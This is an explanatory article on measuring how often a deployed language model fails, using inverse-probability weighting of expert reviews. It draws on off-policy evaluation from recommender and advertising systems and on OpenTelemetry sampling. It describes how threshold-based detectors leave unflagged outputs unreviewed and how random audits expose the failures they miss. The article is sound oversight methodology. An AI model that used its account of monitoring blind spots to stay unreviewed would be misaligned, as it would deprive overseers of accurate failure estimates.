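# Recording selection probabilities in AI oversight: lessons from off-policy evaluation in recommender and advertising systems

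## Why systems that observe only some outcomes record selection probabilities

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. Engineers developed it for recommender and advertising systems, which observe outcomes only for the items they show. A news site's log, for example, records whether a reader clicked the article on the page, but not whether the reader would have clicked a different one. Engineers therefore partly randomize each choice and record its probability when the system makes it. Analysts can then use these probabilities to correct for the system's tendency to choose some items more often than others.

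Human oversight of AI systems has the same gap. A widely used language model produces far more outputs than experts can read, so some rule has to pick the ones they see. Often a detector (a classifier or second language model that scores outputs for signs of failure) sends every output that scores at or above a threshold to review. The experts' verdicts cover only the outputs that the rule picked. To estimate from these verdicts how often the model fails overall, one also needs the probability that each output would reach an expert.

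### What the log of a news slot contains

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service for decisions such as which article to show in the top slot of a news page. On each visit, the system observes a context x, such as the reader's location and browsing history. It then chooses an action a, here the article to display, and receives a reward r of 1 for a click or 0 for none. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit and the resulting records logged bandit feedback.

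Ordinary labelled data are more informative than click logs. Once someone has labelled a photograph "dog", researchers can use that label to evaluate any image classifier, including one built later. They can use a click on a sports article to evaluate only the decision to show that article to that reader. The click provides no information about how the same reader would have responded to a politics article, and logging more clicks doesn't help if the system never shows politics to such readers.

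Raw averages from such logs can also favor the worse option. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of ad placement on Microsoft's search engine Bing, illustrates this with an old comparison of two kidney-stone treatments. Treatment B succeeded in 83% of cases and treatment A in 78%, yet A did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given B to patients with small stones, who do better under either treatment. The Bing data contained a similar reversal. Users clicked the second ad on a page more often (7.5% against 6.2%) when the ad above it had a high predicted click rate, but less often when the researchers compared pages whose second ads had similar predicted click rates. Splitting the data this way helps only with the causes an analyst has thought of, while a random choice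 is also independent of the rest.

The logging policy is the rule that chose the actions in a log. A simple logging policy for twenty articles picks one of them uniformly at random with probability 0.1 and shows the current favourite otherwise. The favourite then appears with probability 0.9 + 0.1/20 = 0.905, and each of the other nineteen with probability 0.1/20 = 0.005. The probability of showing the article that was actually shown is its propensity, p, and the complete log entry is (x, a, r, p).

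### Why dividing by the probability works

Suppose an editor wants to know what click rate some other policy h would have achieved over the same N visits, where h(x) is the article it would pick in context x. The editor keeps the visits in which the logged article happens to match h's pick, divides each reward by its propensity, and averages over all N visits, including those without a match:

V̂(h) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{h(xᵢ) = aᵢ} · rᵢ / pᵢ

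The term in braces equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, a set of lecture notes, prove in a few lines that this estimate is right on average. Take one visit with context x, and let v be the average reward of h's pick in that context. The logging policy shows that pick with probability p, and the visit contributes nothing in any other case. When it does contribute, the contribution averages v/p. Its expected value is therefore

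p · (v/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = v

and the probability cancels. Averaging over contexts gives the value of h. The argument requires no model of why readers click. It does require that the recorded p be the true one, and that p be above zero for every action h would take, a condition called support.

Under the twenty-article policy, a particular article other than the favourite appears about 50 times in 10,000 visits from similar readers. If 4 of those 50 readers click, dividing by the selection probability gives an estimated click rate for always showing the article of (4/0.005)/10,000, or 8%, the same as 4 out of 50. Each click has a weight of 1/0.005, or 200, so one more click would have raised the estimate by two percentage points. Smaller probabilities give larger weights, and Agarwal and Kakade show that the variance grows roughly with the square of the weight.

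A log that records selection probabilities can be used to evaluate many policies, including ones nobody had thought of when the data was collected. An A/B test runs competing policies live on separate shares of the traffic, so the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of policies. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the data needed with weighted logs grows only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

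Survey statisticians had used the same cancellation since 1952, when Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a way to estimate a population total from a sample whose members had unequal chances of selection. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling*, a paper on the Statistics Canada website, writes the estimator as the sum of y/π over the sampled units, where y is the quantity of interest and π is the unit's probability of being included. Each unit in the population has an indicator s, equal to 1 if the unit enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The expected value of s is π, so the unit's expected contribution to the sum is π · y/π = y. The derivation for logged articles is the same, except that s equals 1 when the logged article matches.

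Medical researchers who weight observational data in this way usually have to estimate the probabilities, because no one set them. An experimenter who controls the assignment can compute them from the design, as *A Unified Theory of Regression Adjustment for Design-based Inference* (2018) points out. Operators of recommender systems and review pipelines also control the selection, so they don't have to estimate the probabilities as long as someone records them.

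### From clicks to expert verdicts

In oversight the context is a model output, together with whatever the selection rule uses, such as the detector's score. The action is "review" or "pass over". The reward is the expert's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound output. The policy of interest is "review everything", which nobody can afford to run. Since that policy picks "review" every time, the matching entries in the log are exactly the reviewed outputs, and the estimator becomes

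estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ (over reviewed outputs) yᵢ / pᵢ

with y as the verdict and p as the probability that the output reached review. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of a mean. No approximation enters at this step, so the inclusion probability in oversight is the propensity of the action "review".

*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) uses both vocabularies. Its policy is a list of inclusion probabilities, one for each item that might receive an expensive label. In the simplest design, an independent weighted coin flip decides whether each item is labeled. One example is effectively a review pipeline, in which a radiologist reviews scans to evaluate a cancer-prediction model.

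The two settings differ, mostly in ways that make oversight easier. A review decision has two possible actions, and the estimate uses the probability of only one of them. An audit rate of 1 in 100 produces a weight of 100. Advertising can be much harder. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released data from the advertising company Criteo in which each action is a whole banner of one to six products. A banner's probability is the product of the probabilities for its slots, so the average weight rises from about 12 for one-slot banners to about 3.5 billion for six-slot ones.

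A second difference is that every visit to the news page yields a reward for some article, whereas an output that the rule does not select for review yields no verdict. The operator still needs at least a count of all the outputs that could have gone to review in the period, because N in the formula includes those that were not selected. Survey statisticians call such a list or count the frame. An engineer short of storage might delete the records of unreviewed outputs because they look empty, and the count would then be lost unless it was kept separately.

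In recommender and advertising systems, the action affects the outcome. A user clicks on an article because the system displayed it. Changes in what a system displays can also change how people behave afterwards, which is why Bottou and colleagues ask what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". In oversight, a transcript contains the same failures whether or not an expert reads it, so the only randomness in the estimate comes from which transcripts are selected. This makes oversight more like a survey than an experiment. The resemblance is weaker when reviewers block or edit outputs before release, because what users receive then depends on which outputs were selected for review. The estimate also applies only to the period the log covers, and once developers retrain the model on the verdicts, its new outputs are a different population.

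Weighting does not correct mistaken verdicts. If experts overlook a fifth of the failures they read, the weighted total will be about a fifth too low.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts from one week. Its detector flags 1,000, and experts review all of them and find 300 failures. The company also randomly audits the other 99,000, selecting each for review with probability 0.01, which yields 990 reviews and 5 failures.

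| Group | Transcripts | Probability of review | Reviews | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 0.01 | 990 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| All | 100,000 | | 1,990 | 305 | | 800 |

The weighted estimate is 300/1 + 5/0.01 = 800 failures, or 0.8% of transcripts. An analyst who ignored the probabilities would divide 305 failures by 1,990 reviews and report 15.3%, about nineteen times as much, because half the reviews went to transcripts that the detector had flagged. Dividing the 305 known failures by all 100,000 transcripts gives 0.3%, which is too low because it counts every unread transcript as sound.

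The detector's measured performance changes even more. Its recall, the share of all failures that it flags, is 98% (300 of 305) when only reviewed failures are counted, but 37.5% (300 of 800) when the estimated total is used. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are failures, is 30%, and the raw counts are enough to calculate it because experts read every flagged transcript.

That last figure is imprecise because it rests on only five transcripts. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, a 95% interval for its expected value runs from about 1.6 to 11.7. That implies between 160 and 1,170 unflagged failures, and recall between about 20% and 65%. A company could fairly conclude that its detector misses many failures, but could say little about whether it misses a third of all failures or four fifths. Auditing at 4% instead of 1% would roughly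 halve the standard error of the estimated number of missed failures, from about 220 to 110, but would require nearly 3,000 more expert reviews.

The 990 audits in the example are the expected number. If a separate coin flip decided whether to audit each transcript, the total would vary from week to week with a standard deviation of about 31, which would make reviewers harder to schedule. Skalnes and Oberst propose a design that keeps the intended probabilities but fixes the sample size, and they prove that in large samples the estimate's variance is never higher than with separate flips. With failures this rare, the gain in precision would be negligible, so the practical benefit is a predictable workload.

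They also describe an estimator that starts from a cheap prediction f for every item, reviewed or not, and uses the expert labels to correct it:

(1/N) Σ (over all outputs) fᵢ + (1/N) Σ (over reviewed outputs) (yᵢ − fᵢ) / pᵢ

A detector score, rescaled as a probability of failure, could serve as f. Even poor predictions leave the estimate unbiased if the inclusion probabilities are correct and the predictor was fixed in advance. Good predictions also shrink the differences that the weights multiply. They would help little in the example if the detector gave the five missed failures scores near zero, because y − f would stay close to 1 for those transcripts, each of which carries a weight of 100.

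None of this can be calculated from the verdicts alone. If the 990 audits had come from 9,900 unflagged transcripts at a rate of 0.1, the experts could have returned the same 1,990 verdicts. The five failures would then represent 50, and the estimated recall would be 86%.

### How the practice developed

Early advertising logs often lacked selection probabilities. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) used about a month of records from an online advertising company, with no logged randomization. There were 35 million events for training and 19 million for testing. In place of the missing probabilities, Strehl, Langford and Kakade used the frequency with which each ad had appeared on each web page. They reasoned that a system that always shows one ad on Monday and another on Tuesday resembles, over the two days together, a system that flips a coin, provided that the visitors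 and their responses are alike on both days. The method distinguished a learned policy from a random one, with estimated click rates of 1.9% and 1.5% respectively, but it depends on that assumption about the visitors.

Yahoo! randomized on purpose. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes how the company showed a share of its front-page visitors articles drawn uniformly from a pool of about twenty. Ten days in November 2009 produced some 40 million events. Equal probabilities made the weights all the same, so the researchers could simply keep the events where the article shown was the one the tested policy would have chosen, and average the clicks. This left only about one event in twenty for each evaluation. The estimates came very close to the click rates that the same policy achieved with live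 traffic on each day. This is some of the best evidence that the method works in practice, since the live system departed from the theory in several ways, with articles coming and going and readers returning.

Uniform random choice is too disruptive for a search engine that earns money from every page, so Bottou and colleagues made a smaller random change on Bing. An ad has to clear a minimum score, the reserve, to appear in the prominent position above the search results. For a slice of traffic, the engine multiplied that reserve by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The experiment covered 22 million result pages over five weeks. Because the log recorded the multiplier drawn for each page, the researchers could reweight the pages to estimate how the system would have performed with higher or lower reserves, without a new experiment for each setting.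 They write that the data must come from "an experiment involving active randomization".

Researchers outside the large companies had little data to work with until the Criteo release, which Lefortier and colleagues present as the first public dataset of its type with accurately logged propensities. It holds over 103 million ad impressions. To limit its size, they kept every impression that led to a click and a random 10% of the rest, so anyone who uses the data has to count each unclicked impression ten times. The calculation is the same as in the transcript example, where one group is kept for certain and the other at a known rate. However, Criteo had the advantage of knowing which impressions had led to clicks before it thinned the data, while a review pipeline has to choose what to review before it knows the verdict.

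A log from a single policy gives no direct way to check an estimate of how another policy would have performed. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) makes this check possible with about 26 million records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. For seven days in November 2019, the site randomly assigned each page view to either a policy that chose items uniformly at random or an adaptive policy that favoured items with a good click record. Analysts can estimate either policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the actual rate. The dataset includes the probability of showing each item at each position, which the researchers computed by simulation from the policy parameters used during the experiment rather than recording it from the live system.

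## Which probability to record when items pass several filters

In the worked example, one random draw decided whether an unflagged transcript reached an expert. Most pipelines have more steps. A company may store only part of its traffic, audit part of what it stores, put the audited transcripts in a queue with limited room, and let reviewers skip some of them. Each step changes the probability the company should record.

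Every output, reviewed or not, has an inclusion probability, which is the probability that it passes every step and receives an expert's verdict. If the selection were repeated many times on the same week of outputs, with the same detector scores and settings but new random draws, the inclusion probability would be the share of repetitions in which an expert reviewed the output.

The number depends on where the path starts. If the question is only about stored transcripts, the path starts at storage and N is the number of stored transcripts. If it is about everything the model produced, the path includes the storage step, and the operator needs a count of outputs taken before storage.

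### Four numbers that look similar

Suppose the company in the worked example now stores each unflagged transcript with probability 0.5 and audits each stored one with probability 0.01, using a separate draw. It still stores and reviews all 1,000 flagged transcripts. Experts then read about 1,495 transcripts a week, of which about 495 are unflagged. For each of those 495, the logs could contain several numbers that look like the right one to divide by.

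| Number | Value for this transcript | Weight it would give |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Calibrated estimate of failure | 0.02 | 50 |
| Share of all transcripts reviewed | 0.015 | 67 |
| Configured audit rate | 0.01 | 100 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.005 | 200 |

People often confuse a model's score for an item with the probability that the system selects it. Bram van den Akker, a machine-learning scientist at Booking.com, said on the podcast Recsperts that teams new to the subject tell him they already have propensities, and then show him their model's predictions. Most of their systems always pick the highest-scoring item, so its propensity is 1 whatever its score. Likewise, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 sends an output to review with probability 1 whether the output scores 0.51 or 0.99.

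If a risk estimate is calibrated, about 2% of the outputs with an estimate of 0.02 are failures. The weight, however, depends on the probability that an output receives any verdict, not just a verdict of "failure". An operator may link the two probabilities on purpose, for instance by reviewing each output with probability five times its estimated risk. The probability to record for an output with an estimate of 0.02 is then 0.1.

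The configured audit rate of 0.01 leaves out the storage step, and it can be wrong even for the audit step alone. pkg.go.dev's *Probabilistic Sampling Processor* (2026) documents a sampler for software telemetry in which a priority label on an item overrides the configured rate and forces it to 0% or 100%. One of the sampler's modes uses only 14 bits of randomness, which limits it to 16,384 levels, so an operator who asks for 0.01% can get only 0.006% or 0.012%. With an adaptive sampler, the operator may set only a target number of items, and the software adjusts the rate as traffic changes. OpenTelemetry's *Adaptive Tail Sampling Processor* reports the rates it used, partly so that operators can notice samplers "settling at unexpected rates".

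The overall share of transcripts reviewed, 1,495 out of 100,000, is the wrong probability for both groups, because flagged transcripts had probability 1 and unflagged ones 0.005. Within a group whose members all had the same probability, the share reviewed is a good substitute for that probability. If chance produced 510 audits of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts instead of the expected 495, dividing by 510/99,000 would scale the audited transcripts up to exactly the size of the group. An analyst can do this only if the log shows which group each transcript belonged to.

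### Stages in a row

When the stages use independent draws, their probabilities multiply. If transcripts are stored with probability 0.5 and stored transcripts are audited with probability 0.01, the overall probability of an audit is 0.005, and each audited transcript has a weight of 200.

The probability to record changes if both stages use the same random number, which happens easily when both compute it from the transcript's ID. It is then the smallest of the stages' probabilities. For example, if the number R is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the company might store a transcript when R is at least 0.5 and audit it when R is at least 0.99. Every transcript that qualifies for audit also qualifies for storage, so experts read 1% of all unflagged transcripts and the weight is 100.

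In both cases, an item's overall probability of selection is the probability of passing the first stage multiplied by the probability of passing the next, given that it passed the first. With independent draws, the company audits 1% of stored transcripts. With a shared number, it audits 2% of them because storage has removed the half with low values of R, so the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. An analyst who multiplied the configured rates in this case would double the estimated number of missed failures. The review count can help an analyst notice a shared number, which produces about 990 audits a week instead of 495.

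Filters can share randomness by accident. The telemetry sampler in pkg.go.dev uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that scrambles its input, to turn each item's ID into a number. A setting called the seed changes the result. According to the documentation, if successive layers use the same seed, everything that passes one layer may pass the next. Two layers set to 10% would then let through 10% of the items instead of the 1% the operator expected.

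### How OpenTelemetry records a shared draw

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring software, shares the random number on purpose. Its basic record, the span, describes one operation, and all the spans from one user request form a trace. Engineers want complete traces, but the services that produce the spans may sample at different rates. In OpenTelemetry's example, a website's front end keeps every span, its storage service keeps 1 in 10, and its cache keeps 1 in 1,000. If all three use the same random value for a trace, the storage service keeps every trace that the cache keeps, so 1 trace in 1,000 is complete. With independent draws, 1 in 10,000 would be complete.

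The specification, OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, sets out the procedure:

1. Each trace has a random value R of 56 bits, which is a whole number from 0 to 2⁵⁶ − 1. It normally comes from the end of the trace's ID. A system whose IDs are not random can supply R in a separate field, rv.
2. Each sampler converts its sampling probability p into a rejection threshold T = (1 − p) · 2⁵⁶, the number of possible values of R that lead to rejection.
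3. The sampler keeps the span if R ≥ T and drops it otherwise.
4. If it keeps the span, it writes T into a field named th, in hexadecimal digits without the trailing zeros. A probability of 25% becomes "c" and one of 1% becomes "fd70a4".
5. A later sampler may raise the threshold but never lower it. Lowering it would amount to increasing the earlier sampler's probability after that sampler had already discarded spans.
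6. Anyone who reads the span can compute its adjusted count, 2⁵⁶ / (2⁵⁶ − T). This equals 1/p, the weight in inverse-probability weighting.

The sampler's documentation includes a trace with the random value 9b8233f7e3a151, which is about 61% of the way through the range. A sampler set to 50% has its threshold halfway through the range, so it keeps the trace. A sampler set to 25% has its threshold three quarters of the way through, so it drops the trace.

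A later sampler can treat earlier sampling in two ways. An "equalizing" sampler compares R with the threshold for its own rate, so storage at 0.5 followed by audit at 0.01 gives 0.01, the smaller of the two. A "proportional" sampler multiplies its rate by the probability already recorded, finds the threshold for the product (0.005 in this example), and compares the same R with that. The smallest probability therefore applies when each stage tests the shared random number against its own configured rate. Recording th on the span avoids the risk of working out the probability afterwards from the settings. Even the documentation in pkg.go.dev is inconsistent about which mode is the default.

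Some spans reach the log without a known probability. OpenTelemetry defines no adjusted count for a span without a threshold (th), and it requires samplers to erase th whenever the true probability is unknown. Samplers should also erase th when it contradicts the span's random value (R), for example when a sampled span has an R below th. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* adds a flag, adjusted_count_reliable, for samplers that combine several rules. If an earlier service kept a span without giving a threshold, later services can keep the related spans too, but they mark the count as unreliable and leave th out.

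The specification distinguishes a probability of 1, written "th:0", from an unknown probability, which has no entry. Review records need the same distinction. If an employee forwarded a transcript to an expert because it looked odd, its probability field should be empty. If the field contained a 1, an analyst would think the transcript came from a group that experts had read in full.

OpenTelemetry also forbids samplers from using R to choose the threshold. Suppose an audit supervisor saw that an interesting transcript had narrowly missed selection and raised the day's rate from 1% to 2% to include it. The recorded probability would be 0.02, but the transcript's real chance of review would have depended on whether the supervisor found it interesting.

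As of version 1.55.0, the specification and the sampler built on it are both still in "Development" status. OpenTelemetry has deprecated the older ratio-based sampler, whose exact algorithm it never specified, but developers may not remove or change it until at least January 1, 2027. OpenTelemetry still labels its JavaScript package for combining samplers experimental. But companies are already building on the format. Honeycomb's *How Adaptive Tail Sampling Works in the OTel Collector* (2026) describes a sampler that can keep rare requests and errors at higher rates than routine traffic and writes each decision as a th value.

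### Several routes to review

An output can also reach an expert by more than one route. Suppose a safety team audits outputs at a rate of 0.01 and a quality team independently audits the same outputs at 0.05. The probability that neither team selects a given output is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, so the probability that at least one does is 0.0595, and the output's weight is 1/0.0595 ≈ 16.8. Adding the rates gives 0.06, which double-counts outputs that both teams select. The difference is trivial here, but two audits at 0.5 give a probability of 0.75, and adding the rates would give 1.

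If the teams use the same random number for each output, every output in the 1% audit is also in the 5% audit, and the combined probability is 0.05. OpenTelemetry has ready-made samplers for such combinations. One keeps a span if either of two samplers would keep it, and another keeps it only if both would. If a single draw instead assigns each output to at most one team, no output is in both audits, and the combined probability is 0.06.

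The twenty-article policy also has routes that never overlap, since each visit gets either the favourite or a random draw. On Recsperts, van den Akker discusses a similar policy for ten hotels that gives 5% of users a random draw. The top hotel's propensity is 0.955, but it rises to 0.96 if only five hotels are available, so he advises teams to log which options were available at each decision.

The combined probability applies whichever route selected the output for review. Suppose an analyst merges the two teams' logs but gives each review the weight for its own route, 100 for the safety audit and 20 for the quality audit. Each failure then contributes an average of 0.01 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, so the estimate is twice as high as it should be. Either log alone would have given a correct estimate. To merge them, the analyst must know the quality team's rate at the time for every output in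 the safety team's log.

Nobody knows the probability that a user will report a given output, but the company doesn't need it if it reviews every reported output. Reported outputs then have a selection probability of 1, like flagged ones, and the rest keep the audit rate. This works because the selection probability is defined by holding users' behaviour fixed and repeating only the company's own draws.

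If employees choose which reports to read, the company can't calculate an output's overall probability of review, because those choices have no known probability. It can still estimate the failure rate by counting a reported output only if the random audit also selected it, and weighting that output by the inverse of the audit's selection probability. To do this, the company has to run the audit's random draw for every output, including those already in review, and log the result.

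### Fixed samples, full queues and skipped reviews

If an operator fixes the audit size at 990 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts in the original example, which had no storage step, the selections are not independent, because each transcript selected leaves fewer places for the rest. *Don't Match the Noise* (Farahi and Vashistha, 2026) gives the inclusion probability as m/N when m items are drawn from N without replacement. Here that is 0.01, the same as with separate coin flips.

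A top-k queue, in which experts read the k outputs with the highest scores each day, is more awkward. An output with a score of 0.7 might make the top 200 on a quiet Sunday and miss it on a busy Monday. Whether it is selected depends on the other outputs, but not on chance. Once the scores are fixed, the queue always selects the same 200 outputs, so each of them has a selection probability of 1 and every other output has a probability of 0.

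Some operators add random noise to the scores before ranking them. The selection probabilities then fall between 0 and 1, but each depends on every score in the queue. Weighted reservoir sampling, which Pinterest uses, has the same difficulty. If no formula is available, the operator can save the queue, repeat the random ranking many times and count how often each output is selected. This is similar to the policy simulation used for the ZOZOTOWN dataset. Small probabilities require many repetitions. For example, estimating a probability of 0.001 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 selections, or about 100,000 runs.

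The selection rule can also change when a buffer fills. OpenTelemetry's adaptive sampler holds each trace in memory until it has enough spans to decide whether to keep it. When the buffer is full, the sampler decides on some traces early under a separate policy and counts them under their own label, so analysts can tell that a different rule applied.

Suppose a random audit at 1% selects 1,500 transcripts and the experts have time for 1,000. If the operator picks the 1,000 at random, each transcript passes this step with probability 2/3, and its weight becomes 1/(0.01 × 2/3) = 150. The operator knows the 2/3 only after the audit selects the transcripts, but the estimate is still right on average because the second draw is random whatever the first one selects. If the queue instead closes once it is full, transcripts from late in the day have little or no chance of review, and their failures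 go uncounted even though the audit rate in the log still shows 0.01.

Skipping is worse than overflow because nobody designs it. Suppose experts read 890 of 990 audited transcripts, find 5 failures and skip the other 100. If they skipped at random, the weight is 99,000/890, or about 111, and the estimate is 556 missed failures. But reviewers may skip transcripts that are long or in languages they read poorly, and the detector may do badly on those same transcripts. Without an assumption about why they skipped, the 100 unread transcripts could contain from 0 to 100 failures, so the estimate of missed failures could be anywhere from 500 to 10,500.

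The operator can narrow this range by drawing 20 of the 100 skipped transcripts at random and requiring someone to read them. Each of the 20 has a selection probability of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 and a weight of 500. The operator can do this only if the log records selection and review separately, because otherwise a skipped transcript looks the same as one the audit never chose.

### Thompson sampling

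Some systems choose at random without computing the probability of each choice. The best-known example in recommendation is Thompson sampling. The system keeps a range of plausible values for each article's click rate, draws one value at random from each range and shows the article with the highest draw. Articles with uncertain click rates sometimes win, which lets the system learn more about them. The log records which article was shown but not the probability of showing it.

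Jeunen (2025), in *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling*, derived these propensities. For article 1 to win with a draw of r, every other article must draw a lower value. Adding up over all values of r gives

p₁ = ∫ f₁(r) · F₂(r) · F₃(r) ⋯ Fₙ(r) dr

where f₁ is the probability density of article 1's draw and Fⱼ(r) is the probability that article j draws less than r. With two articles and normal distributions, this reduces to a textbook formula. If the estimated click rates are 5% and 4%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the better article wins with probability 0.76. If more data shrinks both standard deviations to a quarter of a point, the probability rises to 0.998, although the estimates haven't changed. A propensity computed later from the updated model would therefore be wrong for the earlier decision.

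Before this, teams could only estimate the propensities by repeating the draws many times, which Jeunen says takes too much computation for most applications. Some fell back on the method Yahoo! used, which needs uniformly random data. Jeunen reduces the calculation for normal distributions to a function that standard software can evaluate, and gives an exact sum for click rates that follow Beta distributions, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes. In simulations, estimates based on these propensities approached the true value as the amount of data grew.

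The number of terms in the Beta sum grows with the product of the other articles' counts, so ten articles with 100 recorded non-clicks each would need about 10¹⁸ terms. Evaluating the integral numerically would take far less computation. The integral is valid only if the articles' draws are independent. If the system instead draws one set of model weights and scores every article with it, the draws are correlated and the calculation must account for the correlations.

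A review pipeline could create the same problem by drawing a plausible failure risk for each output and sending the outputs with the highest draws to experts. It is easier to first set a review probability for each output, by any method, and record it, then use a random number to decide with that probability whether experts review the output.

### Why the variance also depends on pairs

The inclusion probabilities are enough to estimate the number of failures. To say how precise the estimate is, an analyst also has to know whether outputs tend to enter the sample together. The joint inclusion probability pᵢⱼ is the probability that experts review both output i and output j. The variance of the estimated total is

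Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ pⱼ) · (yᵢ / pᵢ) · (yⱼ / pⱼ)

where both sums run over all outputs and pᵢᵢ is simply pᵢ. With a separate coin flip for each output, pᵢⱼ = pᵢ pⱼ for every pair of different outputs, and those terms vanish. Only the terms for single outputs remain. In the worked example they give an estimated variance of 5 × 0.99/0.01² = 49,500, and so the standard error of about 220 failures already given.

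Now suppose the audit selects whole conversations at 1% and experts review every output in them. Each output still has an inclusion probability of 0.01, so the estimate is still 500. But two outputs from the same conversation now have a joint inclusion probability of 0.01, a hundred times higher than with separate flips. If all five failures came from one conversation, the estimated variance is 25 × 0.99/0.01² = 247,500 and the standard error is about 497, almost as large as the estimate. An analyst who had only the individual inclusion probabilities would still report a standard error of about 220.

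Shared random numbers also create such groups. Under OpenTelemetry's scheme, when each service uses its own rate, the probability of keeping both of two spans from the same trace is the smaller of their individual probabilities. The telemetry sampler in pkg.go.dev can hash the name of the machine that produced a log record. With 100 machines and a 10% rate, it keeps every record from about ten machines. Each record had a 10% chance of being kept, but if machines differ, we learn little from the sample about the other ninety. Similarly, hashing a user's ID to choose transcripts for review selects all of a user's transcripts or none of them.

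Fixed-size samples have a small effect in the opposite direction. For an audit of m items out of N, Farahi and Vashistha give the joint probability that two particular items are both audited as m(m − 1)/(N(N − 1)). With 990 items out of 99,000, this is about 0.1% lower than if each item were selected independently at the same rate. They need this probability for the estimate itself as well as its variance, because their method compares two datasets through the similarity of pairs of items. They therefore weight each audited pair by the inverse, N(N − 1)/(m(m − 1)), which is about 10,010 here. The same weight would apply to an estimate of how many pairs of transcripts contain the same kind of failure.

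An operator can compute these joint probabilities from a few recorded fields instead of storing one for every pair, which would take about two million entries for 1,990 reviews. The fields are the method used to draw the sample, an identifier for each cluster of transcripts that entered the sample together (such as those from one conversation or user), and an identifier for each stratum (a group from which the operator drew a separate sample), with its size and the number drawn. Some designs allow no unbiased variance estimate even with complete records. If an operator reviews every hundredth transcript from a random starting point, two neighbouring transcripts can never both be in the sample, so their joint probability is zero and the data contain no information about how such pairs vary together. Drawing at least two transcripts at random from each stratum avoids this problem.

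## Why the selection rule must contain chance

A log can hold the exact inclusion probability of every output and still not show how many failures the detector missed. The argument for this has two premises:

1. Inverse-probability weighting can estimate the failures in a population only if every output in that population had a probability above zero of expert review.
2. A detector with a fixed threshold leaves every unflagged output with a probability of zero.

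It follows that if a fixed threshold is the only route to review, even a perfect log cannot yield the number of missed failures.

Without the random audit, the weighted estimate in the worked example would be 300 failures, all in flagged transcripts, although the true total is 800. The log would look the same whether none, 500 or all of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts were failures. The detector's recall could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%, and no formula applied to the log can narrow that range without an assumption about the unread transcripts.

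### What weighting does with unsupported outputs

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, calculated the error that follows when a logging policy never takes some of the actions an analyst wants to evaluate. The estimate is too low, on average, by the expected reward of those actions. For the policy "review everything", this becomes

bias = −(1/N) Σ (over outputs with p = 0) yᵢ

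which is −500/100,000, or half a percentage point, in the example. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, derive the same formula for ranked lists. Weighting in effect counts every unsupported item as having a reward of zero, so an unread transcript counts as a sound one.

More data doesn't reduce this error. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, a learning algorithm can pick a bad policy over a good one if too many of the actions those policies would take had no chance of appearing in the log. A company that compares detectors using its review log has the same problem. Suppose a new detector would catch all 500 failures that the old one missed and half of the 300 it caught. The log contains verdicts only for transcripts that the old detector flagged, so the company would count 150 failures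 for the new detector and 300 for the old one, although the new one would catch 650.

The premise about support is slightly too strong as it stands. Outputs that cannot be failures add nothing to the bias, so an operator could safely exclude, say, a fixed message that the service is offline. An operator can also choose a narrower question. Sachdeva and colleagues describe three ways to work with a log that lacks support, and each gives something up:

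- Restricting the actions to those with support would limit the estimate to flagged transcripts. That gives the detector's precision but not its recall.
- Extrapolating rewards would fill in the missing verdicts with a model's predictions, so the answer would depend on the model.
- Restricting the policies would allow only comparisons that barely touch the unread transcripts. If experts have read everything that scored above 0.5, the log shows how many known failures a threshold of 0.6 would miss, but not how many more a threshold of 0.4 would catch.

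They found the last approach particularly effective for learning recommendation policies, where a good policy close to the current one is often enough. It doesn't help count missed failures, because a policy of reviewing everything differs from the threshold rule on 99% of transcripts.

### Whether a threshold leaves any chance

Selection by a threshold sometimes involves chance already, because a language model used as a detector may score the same transcript differently on two runs. A transcript it passed over on one run might have reached an expert on another, and an operator could estimate the probability of that by running the detector many times. But the transcripts that matter most are the ones the detector scores low on every run, and their probability of reaching an expert would still be close to zero.

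Changing the threshold over time can also create some support. If the operator set it at 0.5 on some days and 0.3 on others, for reasons unrelated to the transcripts, outputs scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 had a chance of review, but those scoring below 0.3 still had none. Strehl and colleagues used similar reasoning for ads that changed from day to day.

Tanaka and colleagues look for chance outside the selection rule. Their method is for sites that always show a user the same ranked list. The chance comes from users, who may or may not click each item. The researchers weight each purchase (or other result of a click) by the probability of the click under the new ranking divided by its probability under the old one. This requires every item that users might click under the new ranking to have had some chance of a click under the old one. It also requires the value of an item, once clicked,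 not to depend on the other items in the list. The nearest equivalent in oversight is a user who reports a bad output. But users can't report failures they don't notice, and nobody knows how likely they are to report the ones they do.

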